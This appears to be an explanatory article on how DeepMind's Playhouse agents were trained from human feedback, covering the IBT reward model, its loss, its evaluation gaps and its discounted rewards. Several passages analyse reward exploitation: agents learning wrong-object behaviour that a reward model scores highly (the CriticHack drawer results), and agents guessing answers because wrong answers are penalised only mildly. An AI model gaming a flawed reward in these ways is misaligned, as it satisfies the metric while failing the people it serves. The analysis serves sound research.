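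Random mistakes matter less with five million marks because they partly cancel out during training, but a habit shared by most raters does not. The team suspected that raters concentrate on immediate changes, which are easier to judge than steps that help much later. For example, if a solver has to clear a shelf before building a tower there, a rater who doesn't see the purpose may mark the clearing as irrelevant. Training on many such marks could make the agent short-sighted.

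Every mark also counts the same. If the solver picks up the orange duck, carries it into the bedroom and leaves it on the floor, the guidelines suggest two positive marks and one negative, even though the request has failed. Playhouse raters have only one size of negative mark, whereas a sketch can show a large drop and a trainer using COACH can punish a serious mistake more strongly. The team thought judgments over longer stretches could capture distant consequences better but would give the agent less frequent feedback to learn from.

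## Turning marks into a reward model: the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry method

A mark records a rater's judgment of one instant of one recording, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step, including in episodes that no rater has watched. The team therefore trained a network to assign a utility *U* to an episode up to any given moment. The utility should rise where raters placed positive marks and fall where they placed negative ones. The team called this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model, taking "inter-temporal" from the economists' term for choices between earlier and later outcomes.

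### Positive, negative and unmarked pairs

Take two moments of the same episode, *t*₁ and a later *t*₂, with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. A positive mark between them counts as a preference for the later moment, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The pseudocode in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns this into a penalty for each pair:

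$$L(t_1,t_2)=\begin{cases}-\ln\sigma(u_2-u_1) & \text{only positive marks in between}\\[2pt] -\ln\sigma(u_1-u_2) & \text{only negative marks in between}\\[2pt] C\,(u_2-u_1)^2 & \text{no marks in between}\end{cases}$$

The first two lines are the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. The third penalizes changes in utility over stretches where raters marked nothing. *C* sets how much those stretches count, and the paper gives no value for it. The algorithm goes through all pairs of moments in an episode, skipping any pair with both positive and negative marks between them. The team trained on batches of 96 episodes.

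The raters in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* could also prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Playhouse raters don't make the last two judgments explicitly. Instead, the algorithm treats an absence of marks as "equally good" and a mixture of positive and negative marks as "can't compare".

The formula in the main text of the Playhouse paper differs from the pseudocode and is most likely a mistake in the write-up. For a positive mark it gives ln σ(*u*₁ − *u*₂), with the subtraction reversed and no minus sign in front. These two differences partly cancel, since minimizing this quantity still pushes the later utility above the earlier one. But the quantity has no lower bound, and training would push hardest on the pairs that are already in the right order. The pseudocode corrects the worst errors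 most strongly, as a Bradley-Terry loss should.

### A duck in the pantry

Suppose a setter asks for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf. The solver picks up the duck (a positive mark), carries it into the pantry (negative), then finds the bedroom and puts the duck on the shelf (positive). Choose one moment from each stretch between the marks:

- *A*: the solver has not yet touched the duck.
- *B*: it is carrying the duck.
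- *C*: it is standing in the pantry with the duck.
- *D*: the duck is on the shelf.

Early in training, the network might give these moments utilities of 0, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.

| Pair | Marks in between | Should be higher | Utilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* | + | *B* | 0 and 1.2 | 0.263 |
| *B*, *C* | − | *B* | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.693 |
| *C*, *D* | + | *D* | 1.2 and 0 | 1.463 |
| *A*, *C* | + − | skipped | | |
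| *B*, *D* | − + | skipped | | |
| *A*, *D* | + − + | skipped | | |

The total loss on the three usable pairs is 2.42. The network ranks the pick-up correctly, but it does not score the pantry as a mistake, and it ranks the last pair backwards. The last pair produces the largest correction, which raises *D* and lowers *C*. Lowering *C* also reduces the loss on the pair *B* and *C*. Utilities of 0, 1.2, 0 and 1.2 would put all three pairs in order, with a loss of 0.263 each, or 0.79 in total.

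The algorithm compares far more than four moments, though. If each of the four stretches lasts 40 observations, or about 11 seconds, the episode contains 12,720 pairs of observations. Of these, 4,800 have marks of only one sign between them, another 4,800 have marks of both signs and are discarded, and 3,120 have no marks between them. Three marks therefore produce 4,800 comparisons, but these overlap so much that they carry far less information than 4,800 separate judgments would.

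The pseudocode covers whole episodes, but the agents trained on windows of 50 observations, about 13 seconds. If the reward model also trained on these windows, most would contain one mark or none, and mixed pairs would be rarer than in this example.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also built preferences from moments within a single recording. The data were 876 corrections in which people interrupted a robot, and one hypothesis was that the value of the robot's behaviour fell until the person stepped in. One version compared only neighbouring time steps. Another compared randomly sampled pairs of steps from before the interruption, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. Wang also tried assuming that the value rises to a peak and then drops, which meant estimating where the peak was. Playhouse raters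 marked the moments when things got better or worse, so their data don't require that estimate.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

As in any Bradley-Terry model, the formulas depend only on differences between utilities, and here both utilities always come from the same episode. A final utility of 3 in one episode and 2 in another therefore doesn't mean that the first episode went better.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, makes this point with a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which gives no basis for ranking a poem against a program. The Playhouse data likewise contain no comparisons between episodes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, also concludes that utilities learned from preferences are meaningful only for ordering items like those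 compared in training. It therefore makes sense to reward agents for changes in utility rather than for its level.

In their work on robot arms, Cabi and colleagues fixed the absolute level of the reward. They penalized the model if a frame that an annotator had sketched above 0.85 scored less than 0.9, or if a frame sketched below 0.85 scored more than 0.7. This penalty had ten times the weight of the ranking penalty. IBT has no such penalty, so no particular value of *U* means that the solver has finished.

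The skipped pairs may be a bigger problem. In the duck example, no usable pair connects the start of the task with its successful end. Utilities of 0, 1, −4 and −3 would order all three usable pairs correctly with a total loss of 0.63, lower than the 0.79 above. But the final state, with the duck on the shelf, would then score three points lower than the starting state, so an agent rewarded for changes in utility would do better by standing still than by making a mistake and correcting it.

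A sketched curve avoids this, because the annotator draws a height for both the start and the end. The Playhouse network has to learn how the two compare from other episodes, such as ones where the solver goes straight to the bedroom and there are only positive marks between the start and the end. This probably works much of the time, since neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar scenes. But the utility depends on the whole history of the episode, so the network can in principle score the same shelf differently after a detour.

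The size of a change in utility is also easy to misread, because it measures how consistently raters approve of an event, which can differ from how much the event matters. Suppose raters mark many nearly identical events, 77 positive for every 23 negative. The average penalty for pairs on either side of such an event is lowest when the utility rises by ln(77/23), or about 1.2. With 95 positive marks for every five negative, the best rise is about 2.9. Raters may nearly all approve when the solver picks up the right object but disagree about whether it then puts the object "near" the table. The pick-up would then earn more reward than the placement, though the setter wanted the placement.

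Missing marks also shrink the rise. If *C* were 1, and half the raters marked an event as positive while the rest left it unmarked, the best rise would be only about 0.22. A success that raters easily overlook would earn little reward even if nobody thought it was wrong.

If every rater marks an event as positive, no rise in reward minimizes the penalty, because a larger rise always lowers it further. *ResponseRank* describes the same problem for ordinary preference data and suggests that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep the gaps finite. Cabi and colleagues used a ranking penalty that falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1 and stays there.

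*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This keeps the probability of any choice at or above 5%, so a single careless answer can't add more than about 3.0 to the loss. The Playhouse pseudocode makes no such allowance, so if a rater clicks the wrong button on an event where the network's output rises by 5, that adds about 5 to the loss.

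The formula treats all marks as equally important and ignores how many lie between two moments. Several marks still add up in practice, because each has its own pairs of moments just before and after it. If each of three positive marks raises the utility by 1.2, together they raise it by 3.6. But the formula cannot weigh one serious mistake against two small steps forward, because it skips every pair of moments with both positive and negative marks between them.

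When an episode contains several instructions, the utility can't fall back to zero each time the setter gives a new one. If the solver completes one request and then another, and raters place only positive marks, every moment after the last mark should score higher than every moment before the first. The utility is therefore a running tally of what the solver has done well or badly so far, rather than a measure of progress on the current request.

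### The agent's network with one more output

To keep such a tally, the reward model, like the agent, must process images and text and retain information over time. The team therefore reused the agent's design, a larger version of MIA with eight transformer layers instead of four and 71 million parameters. For the reward model, they added a small network that turns the output of the LSTM memory into a single number, the utility.

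At each moment, the model receives only the images and dialogue that the solver has had so far, which suits its later use in scoring agents partway through a task. The memory matters because some instructions depend on earlier events. If the setter asks the solver to put a duck back where it came from, the latest image alone can't show whether the solver chose the right place.

The reward model began training with the parameters of an imitation-trained agent, which could already connect the word "duck" with the ducks on the screen. With random initial parameters, it would have had to learn vision and language largely from the marks, and an episode of about 1,125 observations has only about 14 of them.

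To give the reward model more to learn from, the team added two losses to the Bradley-Terry loss and weighted all three equally. The first was the behavioural cloning loss on recordings of people playing together, and the reward model kept the agent's action outputs so that this loss could be computed. The second was MIA's contrastive loss, which matches images with instructions. The team reported that both additions helped but published no figures.

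The cloning and contrastive losses probably helped because they provide training targets much more often than the marks do. Cloning provides a target at every observation. The contrastive loss does so almost as often, because the setter's latest message stays in the solver's input until a new one replaces it. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the contrastive loss slowed training by less than 1%, and MIA performed worse without it. That result concerns the agent, but the reward model also has to connect words with images.

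Cloning could also have a drawback, because it encourages the network to represent whatever helps predict people's actions, including habits that have no bearing on success. The network must then learn from the marks which of these features matter.

### Swapped instructions and answers

A network can fit many marks without using the instruction. Solvers mostly pick things up because somebody asked them to, so a rule such as "picking something up is good" would predict many positive marks. An agent trained on that rule would pick up whatever was closest.

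To make such rules fail, the team corrupted each episode during training with a probability of 0.33, either swapping the setter's instruction for another from the same batch or replacing something the solver had typed with another utterance. For example, the solver might still put a duck on a shelf, but the instruction would now be to count the chairs. The images are unchanged, so the network can recognise the error only from the words. Similarly, swapping an utterance might replace a sensible answer to a question about colour with "Three beds".

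The team described these episodes as negative examples but did not specify what happened to the existing marks. Presumably the positive ones became negative. The swaps must also have introduced a few errors, because a random instruction will sometimes fit what the solver did.

Newer reward models for robots use the same method. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired robot videos with mismatched instructions while training a model on more than 7,000 hours of recordings. Liang and colleagues point out that mismatched instructions help a model learn which task the robot should be doing, but don't teach it to recognize a failed attempt at that task. When a robot puts the right object in the wrong place, for example, only one detail of the scene shows the failure. Random swaps in the Playhouse mostly produce crude mismatches, so the network has to learn about near misses from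 the raters' negative marks.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes a way to create subtler errors. A model takes a video of a robot succeeding at a task and writes new instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. Each pair of video and instruction gets a score from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal progress and 3 means partial completion, and a checking step discards ambiguous cases. For the duck, such an instruction might name a different shelf in the same bedroom. The Playhouse team's random swaps took less work, since they needed neither a second model to write instructions nor a check on the results.

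A model can also score well by tracking how long the task has been going on, because later moments in a recording of successful work are nearly always better. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on videos of real robots and found that the models' moment-by-moment scores followed the progression of the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. IBT has some protection against this, because negative marks show that later moments can be worse, and the penalty on unmarked stretches discourages a utility that rises steadily. If positive marks heavily outnumber negative ones, however, a model that favours later moments would still score well.

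### Predicting the clicks directly

The team also built a rival that predicts the marks themselves. It had the same body, starting parameters, additional losses and corrupted episodes, but a different output. For each observation, a three-way classifier estimates the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. Training minimises

$$L_{AR} = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x_{\le t},\, y_{<t})$$

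where *y<sub>t</sub>* is what the rater did at time *t* and *x*≤*t* is the episode so far. The model is autoregressive, meaning that its predictions also depend on earlier marks. During training it receives the rater's real marks, and when it provides rewards it receives its own previous outputs. To produce a reward, it draws one of the three outcomes at random according to the probabilities, and the agent gets 1, −1 or 0.

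Agents trained on rewards from this approach did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than agents trained with IBT. The approach still seems the more natural one, since it uses the marks as they are and needs no pairs, skipped cases or utility. The team compared the agents on scripted tasks and in a test where people judged how agents continued recorded situations. The experiments were preliminary, so more tuning might have narrowed the difference.

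The team offered no explanation, but several are plausible. One is that the classifier has to predict when a rater will click, which depends partly on reaction time and attention. If a rater clicks two observations (about half a second) late, the classifier is penalized both for predicting the mark at the right moment and for not predicting it at the recorded one. IBT is much less sensitive to this delay. With 40 observations on each side of the mark, 95% of the pairs that should have counted as positive still do.

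Marks are also rare, with 14 in about 1,125 observations, so a classifier that never predicts one is right about 99% of the time. A classifier trained on this data can still learn from the marked observations, but much of its training goes into estimating how often people click.

The random draws may also have hurt. If the classifier gives a correct placement a 60% chance of a positive mark, an agent that places the object correctly will get a reward only some of the time. IBT always gives the same rise in utility for the same behaviour. A wrongly drawn mark also feeds into the classifier's next predictions, whereas the classifier had seen only marks from people in training.

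Three-way labels worked well in *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used them to train a two-armed robot to fold towels. People labelled whether the robot had advanced, gone backwards or made no progress between two observations, and a classifier learned to predict these labels. A second output estimated whether the task was complete, which gave the summed progress a fixed end point. Mao and colleagues then used the progress estimates to give useful moments more weight in behavioural cloning, and the robot succeeded in 99.4% of trials.

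This result comes from a single task, and no agent practised against the classifier's output as the Playhouse agents did. Still, it suggests that the meaning of the labels caused more of the trouble than the use of three classes. The towel labels described a change over an interval, and a person had actively chosen "no progress". In the Playhouse, the third class might mean that nothing had happened, that the rater had missed an event, or that the rater clicked a quarter of a second later.

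## What the reward model learned to reward

The published evidence on the trained IBT model consists of reward traces from example episodes, a test in which the team swapped an agent's answers, and a graph of the reward agents earned during training. The example episodes come from the validation set, so the model had not trained on them.

### A row of yellow fruits

In one episode, a person asked the agent to make a row of yellow fruits. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plots the reward at each step, which is the change in utility from one observation to the next. The reward rises when the agent picks up a yellow fruit and when it puts one on the floor, both of which raters had marked as positive. It drops when the agent grabs a red fruit, which a rater had marked as negative.

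The red fruit is the most informative case because a network that rewarded every pick-up would have rewarded picking up the red fruit too. Picking up a red fruit takes much the same movements as picking up a yellow one, so the network probably used the colour.

It's less clear that the network got the colour from the instruction. If the agent had already collected several yellow fruits, a red one would stand out even to a network that ignored the setter. Rerunning the model with "red" in place of "yellow" would settle this for the episode. The team ran a similar test on the discriminator in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* but did not report one for the IBT model.

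### Different answers to the same question

In another episode, the agent's correct answers to a question earned positive reward. The network may have been responding to something other than whether the answers were correct. An agent that answers correctly has usually gone to the right room and looked at the right object, while one that answers wrongly may have been facing a wall. A network could therefore predict many of the human judgments from the images alone, or reward any reply that follows a question.

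To test whether the reward depended on the content of the agent's answer, the team reran the reward model on the same episode with different answers. Correct answers earned positive reward and wrong ones negative reward, and incoherent answers were penalized more than wrong but plausible ones. Only the answer changed, so its content must have caused the difference. The original trace could not show this because it contains only what the agent said.

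The difference between the two penalties is surprising because the guidelines told raters to mark wrong answers as negatively as nonsense. One likely reason is that raters disagreed more about plausible answers, such as "blue" for a cyan chair, which would make the drop in utility smaller. Another is that the swapped utterances had already trained the network on nonsense. The penalty for plausible wrong answers is therefore the stronger evidence.

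A mild penalty can also encourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a plausible wrong answer scores −0.5, and silence scores 0. An agent with probability *p* of being right then averages *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) by answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. Guessing can therefore score better than silence even when the agent is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

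One episode can't show how reliably the model scores answers. A network can learn that "brown" is a sensible reply to a question about a table's colour without using the image. If four colours were equally plausible, a network that didn't use the image would still rank the correct one first a quarter of the time. Repeating the test on a few hundred questions would largely rule out luck. The team could also have kept the answer and changed the object's colour to test directly whether the model compares the words with the scene.

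### Reward on training and held-out episodes

During reinforcement learning, the average reward per episode starts at the level of the imitation-trained agent and rises steadily. It is similar on training episodes and on held-out ones, which have house layouts and series of requests that the agent has not practised. If the agent had only memorised where objects were in particular recordings, it would have earned more on the training episodes. So what it learned to do for reward also works with new instructions in new surroundings.

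However, the same reward model produces both curves. Suppose it mistakenly rewards the agent for putting an object down anywhere near the right piece of furniture. The agent could learn to do this in every episode, and both curves would rise even if people became less satisfied with the results. The comparison can therefore show that an agent has memorised its training episodes, but not that the reward model makes the same errors in all episodes.

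Such errors become more likely as reinforcement learning changes what the agent does, because the model must score more behaviour that no rater has judged. The team acknowledged that such a model is useful only "in the neighbourhood of the current policy" and that people must mark more episodes as training proceeds.

In an experiment on building towers, people marked about 66,000 new episodes played by an agent that had already been through reinforcement learning, and the team used those marks to retrain the reward model. The team could also have measured how much accuracy the old model had lost on the new agent's behaviour by comparing its scores for these episodes with the same marks, but published no such comparison.

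People judged the trained agents more successful in live play, so the reward was accurate enough to be useful. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, cautions that an agent's better performance does not by itself show that the reward measures progress accurately. The Playhouse agents continued to imitate people during reinforcement learning, which probably limited the damage a faulty reward could do.

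### The missing accuracy figures

Neither the paper nor DeepMind's article for general readers gives a figure for how often the model agrees with held-out marks. The team could easily have calculated this by checking whether the utility rises across each positive mark and falls across each negative one. If the model were right about 80% of the time, 1,000 independent marks would give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the team had five million marks in total. Even when the team compared IBT with the model that predicts clicks directly, it relied on the performance of the resulting agents.

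Mao and colleagues, whose three-way labels resemble the Playhouse marks, ran a small check of this kind. They compared their model's progress estimates with reference curves for 50 towel-folding recordings. They also tested the model on 12 successful and 12 failed episodes, and it identified every outcome correctly.

A single accuracy figure can mislead when progress is much more common than setbacks, so Liang and colleagues scored the two separately. Their annotators marked completed steps, failed attempts and losses of earlier progress in 1,117 videos of real robots. A program turned these labels into a curve of task completion over time, and the researchers checked second by second whether each reward model's output moved in the same direction as the curve.

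About nine in ten changes in the curve were rises, so a program that always predicts a rise would be right about 90% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, was right less often, 86.5% of the time, when it compared two images at a time, but it had the best result on a measure that weights rises and falls equally. It recognised 92% of the rises but only 35.5% of the falls, and about two thirds of the falls it reported were false alarms. Testing the Playhouse reward model in the same way would require separate figures for positive and negative marks. The red fruit example is a single correct answer in the harder category.

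Another test would suit the Playhouse data particularly well. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured how often a model's score drops around a human-annotated failure and then recovers as the robot corrects it. The score from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, followed this pattern for 57.9% of failures in assembling a toy aeroplane, and for 70.2% after the model was retrained on progress curves built from human annotations.

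The Playhouse episodes with co-pilots contain many such mistakes and corrections. The test would show whether the model handles them sensibly, which is uncertain because IBT training skips the mixed pairs that span a mistake and its correction. But the test wouldn't be enough on its own, because even random scores can do well on it, as Cao and colleagues note.

The team also didn't report accuracy by type of task. Reinforcement learning improved performance on movement tasks more than on answering questions, possibly because the reward model was worse at judging answers. A breakdown would help test this.

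How well a reward model agrees with people can vary widely between tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models' rankings of real robot recordings with people's rankings. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs the way people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. Playhouse requests also range from lifting an object to pushing one object with another.

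The Playhouse model may have made fewer such errors than these results suggest. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors largely to a shortage of recordings of bad behaviour, but Playhouse raters marked many failures by real agents.

### Wrong objects that score well

The team did not report a systematic search for behaviour that earns a high reward but that people would reject. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* why good overall accuracy cannot replace such a search. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward, while the simulator recorded which drawer opened.

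Before this training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When the researchers used the simulator's record of success as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure was higher because the robot had made little progress in most failures, so they were easy to distinguish from successes.

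Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the starting policy:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are the probabilities of an attempt *x* before and after ideal training, *r* is its reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a made-up example with *β* = 0.5:

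| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 20% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.8 | 25% |
| Little progress | 65% | 0.2 | 33% |

The reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, but wrong-drawer failures become more common because they score far above the failures they replace. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would have the same problem. In that arrangement, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong object from 20% to 69%, while in the other two it did not increase this error.

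The formula doesn't apply exactly to the Playhouse, where the agent stayed near its starting behaviour mainly because of imitation, but the same danger exists. If a setter asks for the orange duck, fetching a white one must get less reward than both fetching the orange duck and the other things the agent might do, such as standing still.

The yellow-fruit episode is encouraging in this respect, because grabbing the red fruit appears to have earned less than standing still would. IBT training discourages changes in utility when nothing notable happens, so standing still should earn roughly zero. But the total reward over the whole attempt also matters. If grabbing the red fruit lost the agent 1 point but placing it neatly in the row earned 1.2, the agent would still score higher than by standing still. The team could have checked for this before any reinforcement learning by collecting recordings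 in which the agent used the wrong object and comparing each attempt's total reward with the total for doing nothing.

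## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

With a trained reward model, the agent can practise without a person judging every attempt, but somebody still has to give it tasks. Reinforcement learning needs so much practice that people can do this live only on a small scale. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the agent practised on 2,000 computers that each ran four simulated rooms at a time, which would have required 8,000 human setters at once. The team mainly used setter replay instead. It could also have trained the agent purely on stored recordings, but that would have required a vast number of episodes between people and agents.

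### Replaying a human setter

A practice episode with setter replay has four steps:

1. The software picks a recorded episode and rebuilds the house as it was at the start, with the same rooms and objects.
2. The setter's avatar repeats what the human setter did, step by step, including the typed instructions.
3. The agent controls the solver and acts freely, so it may do something quite different from the solver in the recording.
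4. The reward model scores the agent's behaviour, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

Setter replay dates from 2020, when a copy of the agent played the setter, the player who gives instructions. Early in training, this copy often gave instructions that nobody could carry out. Practising on them wasted computing time, so the team replayed recordings of human setters in half of the practice episodes. The team described replay as helpful but not crucial. By the time of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replay had become the main source of tasks.

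One drawback is that a replayed setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks whether to move the white ball or the red one, it may earn some reward for the question, but nobody answers and it has to guess.

Replayed instructions can also come at the wrong time. Live setters watched the solver before deciding when to give the next instruction, whereas a replayed setter gives it at the recorded time. An agent that needs a minute for a task that took the original solver 40 seconds may get its next instruction before it has finished.

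The replayed avatar can get in the way, for example by disturbing objects in the room. In 2020 the team found that this happened in very few episodes. But two prompts depend on an attentive partner, so the team left them out of its replay-based tests. One asks the solver to hand something over, and the other gives a second task once the solver has finished the first. Both prompts were still in use in 2022, and replay probably gave the agent poor practice at them.

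The other drawback is that the agent can practise only recorded tasks. The 2021 recordings of people playing together contain about 1.1 million instructions, so the number of tasks was hardly a problem. But if the agent is bad at pushing one object with another, researchers can only repeat the recorded tasks of that kind. They can't create new ones or make them gradually harder.

*SIMA 2* describes a later task setter that avoids both drawbacks. Gemini proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current state of a running game, and it can change them while the agent plays. Researchers can also give Gemini the agent's test results so that it sets more tasks in areas where the agent is weak.

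### Setters that imitate people

In 2022 the team tried its own learned setter. It trained a network with the same design as the solver to imitate human setters, then froze the network's parameters while the solver practised with it. Such a setter can produce new tasks and respond to what the solver does, but the practice is useful only if the setter's instructions make sense, can be carried out in the current house, and vary enough to teach the solver something.

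Solvers trained with the learned setter did as well as those trained with replay in live play with people, but significantly worse on the Standardised Test Suite, in which agents continue recorded situations and people judge the results. The situations in this version came from episodes in which people had tried to find instructions that the agent would struggle with. The team suspected that this difficulty explained the gap, so it repeated the comparison on an older, easier set, where the two kinds of solver did equally well.

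The team did not explain why the learned setter prepared solvers less well for hard instructions. One likely reason is that a network trained to imitate people mostly produces typical requests, so the solver rarely practises unusual ones. Another is that its more complicated requests may be garbled or impossible.

There were signs of both problems in 2020. When that year's best agent played setter and named a coloured object, the object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for human setters. The automatic check missed some valid colour words, so even the human figure is too low. The agent's instructions were also slightly shorter, averaging 5.6 words against 6.3. The 2022 setter was probably better, but the team didn't publish these figures for it.

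In games such as Go, agents can improve by playing against themselves, because both sides have the same role and the result provides a reward. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* notes that self-play does not transfer easily to the Playhouse, where the setter and solver have different roles. There is also no score for a good instruction. With a fixed setter, the solver improves but its tasks do not get harder.

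### A reward for raising the utility

The reward for each step is the change in the reward model's utility *U*:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

If the utility rises from 1.0 to 1.4 when the agent picks up the right duck, that step earns 0.4. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (U_{t+1} - U_t) = U_T - U_0$$

Every utility between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting and final utilities matter. An agent that picks up the duck and drops it ten times therefore gains nothing overall if each drop takes away what the pick-up earned. However, *U* depends on the whole history of the episode, so a faulty reward model could still count the tenth pick-up as further progress.

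The team described the goal of training as raising this total, but the algorithm discounted later rewards. It multiplied a reward *t* steps away by *g<sup>t</sup>*, with a discount factor *g* of 0.96. Counting from step 0, a rise in utility of 3 at step 4 is worth 3 × 0.96<sup>4</sup>, or 2.55, and the same rise at step 19 is worth 1.38.

Discounting also stops the utilities in the middle from cancelling. The utility *U<sub>t</sub>* now has a weight of *g*<sup>*t*−1</sup> in the reward for the step that leads to it, and −*g<sup>t</sup>* in the reward for the step after that. Together these make (1 − *g*)*g*<sup>*t*−1</sup>, so the discounted total, called the return, is

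$$R = -U_0 + (1-g)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} g^{\,t-1}\, U_t$$

If the episode ends, its final utility is treated as continuing forever. The weights on the later utilities add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of future utilities, with the largest weights on the nearest ones, minus the current utility. An agent does best by raising the utility early and keeping it high.

This can give a quick partial success a higher return than a slower complete one. Suppose the agent can raise the utility by 2 at step 4 or by 3 at step 19, but not both. The slower option leaves the episode in a better state, but its return is 1.38, compared with 1.70 for the quick one. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem a "semantic trap", in which a robot pursues rewards for intermediate steps at the expense of the task.

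They fix this by also discounting the next utility inside the reward, which becomes *gU*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *U*<sub>*t*</sub>. If the utility counts as zero once the task is over, the discounted rewards always add up to −*U*<sub>0</sub>, whatever the agent does. They can speed up learning, but they can't change which behaviour is best, so a separate reward has to define success.

The Playhouse has no separate reward. Had the team used this remedy by itself, every behaviour would have had the same return and the agent would have had nothing to learn. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, make this clear by splitting the plain difference into two parts. In the notation used here:

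$$U_{t+1} - U_t = (1-g)\,U_{t+1} + \big(g\,U_{t+1} - U_t\big)$$

Only the second part is harmless. The first gives the agent a reward equal to 4% of the utility at every step, which is its entire incentive to do the task.

Ghasemipour and colleagues used the plain difference to train real and simulated robots. Instead of a utility, they predicted how many steps remained until the goal, and the robot earned reward when that number fell. In a block-pushing setup, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised success from 45% to 75%. Collecting eight times as many human demonstrations raised it only to 60%. So the plain difference can work well even though it favors early gains.

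### A horizon of about seven seconds

An agent's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, is commonly measured as 1/(1 − *g*), which is 25 steps for *g* = 0.96. The team did not state this horizon in seconds. The agent's design suggests that the team discounted once per observation, or 3.75 times a second, which would make the horizon about 7 seconds. Discounting more often would make it shorter.

With discounting, a rise in utility of 3 at the end of a typical 39-second instruction is worth less than 0.01 at the start. If that were the only reward, reinforcement learning would do very little to teach the agent to set off in the right direction.

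Marking intermediate progress makes a large difference. Suppose the three positive events in the orange duck example (the pick-up, the bedroom and the shelf) each raise the utility by 1, at 13, 26 and 39 seconds. At the start of the task, the three rises together are worth about 0.16, roughly 20 times as much as a single rise of 3 at the end. Most of that value comes from the pick-up. After the pick-up, the next rise comes at the bedroom and then at the shelf, so the agent can learn a long task as a series of shorter ones.

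Robot experiments also suggest that frequent rewards help. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model annotate the points in robot recordings where progress stalled, reversed or recovered. They trained a progress model partly on these annotations and added the discounted differences in its output to a reward for completing the task. After 30 minutes of training on three insertion tasks, real robots succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with about 23% for robots trained with only the completion reward.

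A short horizon also makes it easier for the agent to learn which actions help. Without discounting, an action taken during the first instruction of an episode would get credit or blame for everything that happened during the later ones. The return would then depend mostly on events the action didn't affect, and the agent would need far more practice.

The horizon was even shorter in 2020, at about two thirds of a second (*g* = 0.9 with 15 actions a second). This limited the agent less because it could earn the reward for resembling people at every moment, whether or not it had just made progress.

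### Necessary steps back

Discounting adds to the team's worry about short-sighted agents because it gives less weight to later rewards. When the only way to reach a goal involves an action that raters often mark as a mistake, the agent is penalized immediately and rewarded only later.

One recorded instruction asked for three red objects in a row, from small to big. An agent that has put them down in the wrong order has to take one out of the row again, which a rater might see as a setback. Suppose this lowers the utility by 1, and finishing the row correctly then raises it by 3. Without discounting, the correction is clearly worthwhile, for a net gain of 2. With *g* = 0.96, it beats standing still only if

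$$-1 + 3 \times 0.96^{k} > 0$$

where *k* is the number of steps between the loss and the gain. This holds for up to 26 steps, or about 7 seconds. Even if the finished row were worth 10, the limit would be only 56 steps, or about 15 seconds. The worry is therefore reasonable for long detours, such as clearing a shelf before building on it, but much less so for quick corrections.

A higher discount factor would help. At *g* = 0.99, the agent in the first example could wait up to 109 steps, or 29 seconds, though learning would probably be slower and less stable. The team did not publish a comparison of different discount factors.

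The problem would also shrink if the reward model did not count a useful step back as a loss. Ghasemipour and colleagues give an example from a two-armed robot that had to insert a peg into a socket but had gripped it at an impossible angle for insertion. When the robot dropped the peg, the predicted number of remaining steps fell because the robot could now pick it up properly, so the robot earned reward for letting go. The prediction came from recordings of how long tasks took from various situations, so it could reflect what usually happened next. A Playhouse rater who saw only a dropped object might have marked the drop as a mistake.

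Imitation probably protects the Playhouse agents somewhat. People in the recordings take things apart and start again when they have to, and the agents kept learning from those recordings throughout reinforcement learning.

### The rest of the training mix

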